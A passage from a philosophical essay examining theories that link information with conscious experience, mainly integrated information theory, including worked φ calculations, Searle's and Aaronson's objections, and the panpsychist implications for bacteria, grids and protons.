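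Covoni and Rovelli's account of experience makes this harder to maintain. They describe experience as "a physical phenomenon, in which knowledge changes", and hold that a subject's gain in knowledge and a correlation between two systems are the same thing seen from different perspectives. If every correlation counted as knowledge, every interaction that changed a correlation would be an experience, which would be panpsychism in the full sense.

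They can avoid this by reserving the word "knowledge" for certain correlations, and they seem to want to, since a note follows Wittgenstein in tying the word to practices. But then having a perspective is not enough for having an experience. Covoni and Rovelli trace the riddle of consciousness to the mistaken assumption that a perspective is not a physical fact. Even if they are right, they still have to explain why a person's perspective comes with experience when an electron's does not. Closer To Truth's *Rovelli's Relational Physics* reports a related doubt from the science writer George Musser, that physics may well be relational but subjective experience does not seem to be.

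## Theories that identify information with experience

Rovelli has to keep correlation separate from experience, but some philosophers and neuroscientists deliberately connect the two. They think information is the best candidate for what links brains to experience, and several accept that experience may therefore be almost everywhere.

### Chalmers's two aspects

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested as a basic principle that information has a physical aspect and a "phenomenal" one, meaning what it is like to be in a given state. His notion of information was close to Shannon's. It required different states that make a difference to what happens next, but the states did not have to be about anything. When someone looks along a paint chart, for example, the differences between the colours she sees match differences between her brain states. On Chalmers's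 principle, the brain states and the experiences are two realisations of the same information.

If the principle covers everything that carries information, very simple things have experiences. A thermostat, for example, may have one state that turns the heating on, one that turns the cooling on and one that does neither. Chalmers considered how we might conceive of its experience in a section called "What is it like to be a thermostat?"

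Searle reviewed the book in 1997 and accused Chalmers of arguing for panpsychism. As Searle reconstructed the argument, a system's organisation produces consciousness by carrying information, and everything carries information, so everything is conscious. Chalmers answered on his website that Searle had missed a qualification two sentences after the passage he quoted, which says the principle applies to "at least some" physically realised information. Chalmers was neutral between a constrained version, on which only certain kinds of information have an experiential aspect, and an unconstrained version, on which all information does. Only the unconstrained version implies panpsychism. He also thought the two-aspect view was more likely to be wrong than right.

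Searle also objected that if everything has information, the notion is empty unless observers give it content. Chalmers replied that everything has mass, yet mass is not an empty notion. The sun's pull depends on how much mass it has, and a system's experience could likewise depend on which information it carries. This is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, but physicists know what mass does, and Chalmers had not settled which information goes with experience. Francis Fallon reports in *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that Koch faulted Chalmers for neglecting the internal organisation of conscious systems.

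### Information without a receiver

Integrated information theory is an attempt to supply the missing constraint. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, and Koch became one of its chief advocates. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version, which appeared in a journal in 2023.

The theory starts from experience. Its supporters hold that every possible experience exists for whoever has it, is specific, forms a single whole, and has definite limits and a structure. They then look for a physical counterpart to each property. On their view, something exists physically if it can affect other things and they can affect it. A conscious system must therefore affect itself as a single whole.

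Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, compare integrated information with Shannon's measure. Shannon's measures correlation, so two thermometers on the same wall share information because the air warms both, although neither affects the other. Integrated information counts only causal influence, which a researcher would find by putting the system into each of its possible states and recording what follows. Shannon's measure also applies to any source and target an engineer chooses, whereas integrated information needs no sender or receiver because it concerns how tightly a system's present state constrains its own past and future. Shannon's bits add up across unconnected channels, but integrated information includes only what the whole does beyond its parts.

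The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a digital camera. Its sensor consists of many photodiodes, which respond to light. Together they carry a great deal of information for anyone who looks at the picture. But the photodiodes do not affect one another, so the sensor as a whole has no integrated information.

Albantakis and colleagues also avoid the problem of which cases to count, which troubled Scarantino and Rovelli. They give each of a system's possible states equal weight, regardless of how often it occurs, and consider what the system would do if someone put it in that state.

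### Two switches in a loop

Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy what the other was doing a moment ago. If A is on and B is off, then at the next moment A will certainly be off and B on. To find out whether the switches form one system, we imagine cutting both links between them and giving each switch a coin toss as its input. The pair would then reach that next state only a quarter of the time. The loss, on the side of effects, is

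φ = p × log₂(p/q)

where p is the probability of the next state with the links intact and q is its probability after the cut. In this case φ = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2. Albantakis and colleagues call the unit an *ibit*, for "intrinsic bit".

Cutting only one link would lose 1 ibit. The rule is to use the cut that loses the least per link. Here both cuts lose 1 ibit per link, and a tie goes to the cut with the larger total loss, so φ is 2. We then do a similar calculation for what the present state implies about the previous one and keep the smaller result, which for the loop is also 2.

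Without the link from B to A, A goes on and off at random while B still copies A. By an engineer's measure, A still sends B a full bit at every step. But a cut that blocks influence from B to A now changes nothing, because there is no such influence. That makes q the same as p, and log₂ 1 is 0, so φ is 0. The theory therefore requires feedback. If one part of a system cannot affect the rest, or the rest cannot affect it, the two are not parts of a single conscious whole.

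Several overlapping groups can have a φ above zero, but the theory allows only one of them to be conscious. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three noisy switches. Switch A alone has a φ of 0.06, A and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. Only the pair is conscious, because it has the highest φ, and the third switch counts as part of its surroundings. Adding a switch can lower φ because a larger system has more possible states, and if the system is noisy, the system's influence may spread more thinly over them.

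φ determines what is conscious. A second quantity, Φ, measures how much consciousness it has, by adding up the φ values of all the causes, effects and overlaps that the system's parts specify within it. Albantakis and colleagues compare three devices that each count eight coins before opening a tollgate. Each has three switches and goes through a cycle of eight overall states. One device has a Φ of 21.01 and another has 3.64. In the third, one switch sends signals to the other two and gets none back, so its φ as a whole is zero. The theory implies that a machine without feedback could match anything a conscious person does and feel nothing.

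Rovelli's account gives the opposite priority, since three devices that served an organism equally well would have equally meaningful states.

### The feeling as the meaning

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi extend the theory to meaning. In their example, Alice sees that the house is on fire and texts Bob. Shannon's theory covers only the transmission of the text to Bob's phone. They hold that the meaning is the structure of causes and effects in Alice's brain, which on their theory is also her experience, so "the feeling is the meaning". Parts of this structure correspond to the house, the fire and the danger. Alice conveys her meaning if her text produces a similar substructure in Bob's brain. If Bob does not read her language, he will get almost none of the meaning, even if his phone receives every letter. Two computer programs could exchange the same texts without meaning anything, because ordinary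 computers have the wrong kind of internal connections for much experience.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also apply this to processes inside Alice. Circuits in her brainstem and hypothalamus monitor and regulate her blood pressure, but in their view this activity signifies nothing, because she does not feel it. Rovelli would have to disagree, since she could die if those circuits stopped tracking her blood pressure. He and the integrated information theorists both think physical systems can have meaning of their own, but they would attribute it to different parts of Alice.

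On this theory, whatever has meaning has a mind, so the Swampman case has a simple answer. A perfect copy of Davidson's brain would have the same internal structure, and so the same meanings, without needing any history. But error becomes hard to explain. If Alice hallucinates a fire, her brain could have exactly the structure it would have if the house were burning. Her experience would then have the same meaning, and nothing in that structure would make it false. It is false because the house is not on fire, but that matters only if her experience is about the house. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi allow that evolution and learning shaped Alice's brain to suit her environment, but they give the environment only this indirect, historical role in what she means. Albantakis and colleagues do not count reference to the world among the essential properties of experience, because they think an experience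 without it is possible. So the theory may explain what it is like for Alice to see a fire, but not what makes her experience about a fire.

### The photodiode, the proton and the bacterium

The best-known argument over integrated information theory appeared in The New York Review of Books in 2013, after Searle reviewed a book by Koch. Koch and Tononi objected in a letter, and Searle replied by quoting them. Tononi had written in 2008 that even a photodiode with two states "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". Koch had written that protons and neutrons have a little integrated information, because each consists of three quarks that nobody ever observes alone, and that "the entire cosmos is suffused with sentience", including the bacteria in our intestines.

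Koch and Tononi replied that they agreed with Searle that the meaning of Shannon's information is in the eye of the beholder. But they said integrated information is different because it consists of differences that make a difference to the system itself. Searle still thought that the photodiode's information exists only for someone who knows what a photodiode does, and he said of protons and smartphones too that "the information is all in the eye of the beholder."

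Fallon sides with Koch and Tononi on this point. The calculation for the two switches used the probabilities with which they affect each other, and it did not depend on what anyone takes "on" to stand for. Searle was right that a photodiode knows nothing, but according to the theory it has a minimal feeling, not knowledge. Fallon adds that Searle always said consciousness depends on special causal powers of the brain, without saying which. Integrated information is a proposal about what those powers are, so Searle might have welcomed it.

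Searle also thought that consciousness cannot spread over the universe "like a thin veneer of jam", because there must be a point where one person's ends and another's begins. The theory does set boundaries, since only the group with the highest φ is conscious. Koch and Tononi inferred that each American is conscious and the United States is not. But *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?*, Scientific American's report on a 2015 workshop, notes the odd implication that if the participants communicated so intensely that the group's φ rose above their own, the group would become conscious and the participants would stop being conscious.

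Koch later became more careful about single atoms, but not about living things. In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, an extract from his book *The Feeling of Life Itself*, he writes that a single bacterium probably has "a tiny glow of experience", because its chemistry is so intricate that its causal power over itself is unlikely to be zero. He thinks an atom may have some experience too, but calls this pure speculation. *E. coli* does have the right general kind of feedback, since the activity of CheA affects the enzymes that adjust the receptors. Nobody has worked out whether the whole cell has a higher φ than some group of its molecules.

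Fallon hesitates to call this panpsychism, because on his account the simplest conscious system needs at least two interacting parts, and rocks and grains of sand have no integrated information. Albantakis and colleagues, however, now allow single units to be conscious on their own. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) conclude that the theory implies that, at any moment, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious patch, and the patches fill space without gaps. Nearly all the patches have experiences so slight that Tononi calls them "ontological dust". A rock as a whole would have no experience, but its constituents would have a little. That fits the ordinary definition of panpsychism, although Barrett and colleagues do not think it counts against the theory.

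This also affects Krzanowski, because requiring a conscious agent rules out meaning in bacteria only if bacteria are not conscious. Someone who accepted both his requirement and integrated information theory could attribute meaning to a bacterium, and perhaps to a proton, which Rovelli's survival condition excludes.

### Why should it feel like anything?

Searle's deepest objection in 2013 would apply even if integrated information could be defined purely by a system's physics, without reference to an observer. He asked why a system with that information should have any feelings.

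The theory's supporters reply that Searle has the order of explanation backwards. They begin with experience, which nobody can doubt, and infer what its physical basis must be like, rather than beginning with matter and trying to derive experience from it. But Fallon notes that one can accept that experience exists and deny that it has any effects, as some philosophers do, so the existence of experience does not logically imply causal power. Tononi calls this step an inference to the best explanation. If so, the claim that experience *is* integrated information needs evidence, and it has to explain that evidence better than weaker claims, such as that brains happen to need integration to be conscious.

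Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, argue that Φ measures how effectively a network with specialised parts spreads information throughout itself, and that the theory mistakes this for consciousness. The human cortex spreads information well, and they propose a function that this serves there, which need not be consciousness. Power grids, social networks and gene regulatory networks also do it well, and they consider the theory refuted because it implies that these are conscious. In their reply, Juel, Mayner and colleagues, including Koch, say that the critique misrepresents the theory's foundations and ignores many essential publications. They also stress that the theory starts from experience and implies that only select physical systems can be conscious. Starting from experience explains how the theory's supporters arrived at their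 measure, but it does not show that the measure tracks experience rather than just the efficient spread of information.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes an objection closer to Searle's in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*. He argues that information is a reduction of uncertainty and that uncertainty requires prior knowledge, but the theory never defines what the system knows. The word "uncertainty" is no more of a problem here than it was in Shannon's entropy, but the theory's assumption that all states are equally likely is harder to defend. If a bacterium's switch spends 99% of its time in state L, the theory still gives L and R equal weights. These weights do not describe how the switch behaves, so it is fair to ask whose expectations they are. Supporters can reply that they are nobody's, and that equal weights are just a way of surveying everything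 the system could do.

Brette also objects that the theory makes experience depend on things that do not happen. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of five units in which one unit is either off or permanently stuck off. The network's Φ is above 10 in the first case and 3.31 in the second, although every unit is in the same state in both. The unit that is merely off contributes because it could have been on. Brette imagines a brain whose colour area is silent either because the person is looking at a grey picture or because a surgeon has cooled it, and suggests that on this theory it will matter whether the cooling device might break down. Supporters can reply that the calculation uses the causal mechanisms that exist at the present moment, so a neuron too cold to fire now contributes nothing, whatever happens later. The more general point is still uncomfortable, because correlation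 also depends on how things could be, while an experience seems to be something that is actually happening.

### Conscious grids

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated that simple circuits can have an enormous Φ, including circuits that only correct errors in data, like those in a compact disc player. If Φ measures consciousness, a large enough circuit of this sort would be far more conscious than a person.

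Tononi accepted the conclusion in a fourteen-page reply. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he even offered a simpler case, a flat square grid of logic gates. Aaronson put the grid's Φ at roughly the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates would give about 1,000. Gates in a single line would have a tiny Φ, however long the line. Tononi replied that science often overturns common sense, and that a grid is not such an implausible candidate for consciousness. When we stare at a blank wall, he argued, we are aware of many places and how far apart they are, and the connections between neighbouring gates in a grid have the same structure.

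Aaronson compared this with a new kind of thermometer on which boiling water turns out to be colder than ice. Nobody would accept the reading as a discovery, because "hot" partly *means* what boiling water is and ice is not. He argued that we likewise fix what we mean by "conscious" with clear cases, such as that people are conscious and toasters are not. A definition can surprise us about fish or fetuses, but it must get the clear cases right. He also thought Tononi was inconsistent about common sense, and at the 2015 workshop he called this "heads I win, tails you lose". Tononi counted it in the theory's favour that it gives a low score to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that people can lose with little effect on their consciousness. But we rely on common sense to dismiss the possibility that the cerebellum has a consciousness of its own that we never hear about, and Tononi would not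 let Aaronson use common sense against the grid.

The charge of inconsistency is strong, though supporters have a partial defence. They can say that removing the cerebellum leaves a person's own reports almost unchanged, which is some evidence about its role in experience, and that there is no comparable evidence about grids either way. But on this defence the data cover only human brains, and the theory's claims about everything else are extrapolations.

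Barrett and colleagues defend the grid result differently. An inactive grid never changes state, so its experience would be an unchanging empty space, without even a sense of time. They conclude that the grid has very little consciousness even though its Φ is huge. This makes the result easier to accept, but only by giving up the claim that Φ alone measures how conscious something is. They also admit that many people will find any amount of consciousness in a grid hard to believe.

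### The dispute since 2023

In June 2023, researchers reported the first results of an "adversarial collaboration" between supporters of integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, who had agreed in advance on experiments that could count against either theory. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in the back of the brain, while global neuronal workspace theory emphasises events in the front. Some results challenged one theory and some the other. That September, 124 scientists signed a statement criticising integrated information theory and noting that some people label it pseudoscience.

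Ned Block, reviewing a later book by Koch in *Science* in 2024, thought the experiments had tested only auxiliary hypotheses and not the core of the theory. For example, someone could accept that the back of the brain matters most for consciousness without believing that experience is integrated information, or that a row of gates is slightly conscious. Block also noted that, under the theory, the gates would be conscious even with no current in their wires.

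The critics published a longer paper in 2025, and so did Tononi and colleagues. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues tried to work out what the evidence does and does not support. The most impressive evidence comes from stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and recording the electrical response on the scalp. When people are in deep sleep or under anaesthetic, the response stays local and looks much the same everywhere. When they are awake, it spreads and varies. An index based on this difference now helps doctors assess brain-injured patients who cannot communicate.

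Tononi's theory inspired the index, and the results fit the theory. They also fit rival theories and what Barrett and colleagues call "weak" integrated information theory, on which integration is one of the things that go along with consciousness in brains. Panpsychism follows only from the "strong" version, which identifies integration with consciousness everywhere. Barrett and colleagues object when researchers describe such an index as an approximation to Φ. An approximation has some limit on its error, but the index is only a proxy, as a country's economic output is a proxy for how well its people live.

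### Does intrinsic information escape the observer?

Relabelling the voltages changed what Block's gate computed, but relabelling a system's states does not change its integrated information. If an engineer swaps the names of A's "on" and "off" states, the two copying switches become two inverting ones, but φ is still 2. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, make invariance under relabelling a general requirement. They argue that objections like Searle's defeat theories that locate consciousness in labels somebody has imposed, but leave room for computational structures that a system has intrinsically. They add that their criteria do not settle which of those structures bear on experience, so Searle's deeper question arises again.

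An observer could also contribute the choice of units and timescale. A brain's φ depends on whether we treat neurons or molecules as the units, and on whether we follow them from one millisecond to the next or over longer steps. Albantakis and colleagues propose to use whichever division gives the highest φ, much as Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed to choose the boundary of an agent by maximising semantic information. That would take the choice away from the scientist, provided that a highest value exists. Barrett and colleagues argue that none exists for real physical systems, at least in the theory's present form. The formulas require that a system's present state alone fixes the chances of its next one. Under many ways of dividing up a brain, earlier states matter as well, and the formulas then give no definite answer. Voltages raise another problem, because there is no way to give equal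 weight to every value of a continuous quantity with no fixed upper or lower limit. So far, researchers have calculated Φ only for small imaginary networks. Integrated information is therefore independent of observers for a pair of ideal switches, but it is not yet well defined for a brain, so we cannot yet say whether it depends on observers there.

The theory also changes which things depend on observers. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that, on this theory, a system without the highest φ exists, at best, only from the perspective of some other conscious being. A mountain, Searle's standard example of something that exists whatever anyone thinks, is presumably not a conscious whole, so it would exist only for those who see or climb it, though its smallest parts might exist in their own right. The human body would very likely depend on observers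 too. Few people who wanted information to be independent of observers would accept these consequences. The theory does offer an answer of sorts to Searle's deeper question, because if conscious wholes are the only things that fully exist, there is no other physical reality from which feeling has to arise.

Using integrated information theory to decide whether a bacterium's state L means "food on the left" would also take a lot of work. We would first have to find out whether the cell, or some part of it, has the highest φ among all the overlapping groups of its molecules. If the cell did, L would mean whatever it feels like to be in L, and that feeling could be exactly the same with the food on the right.
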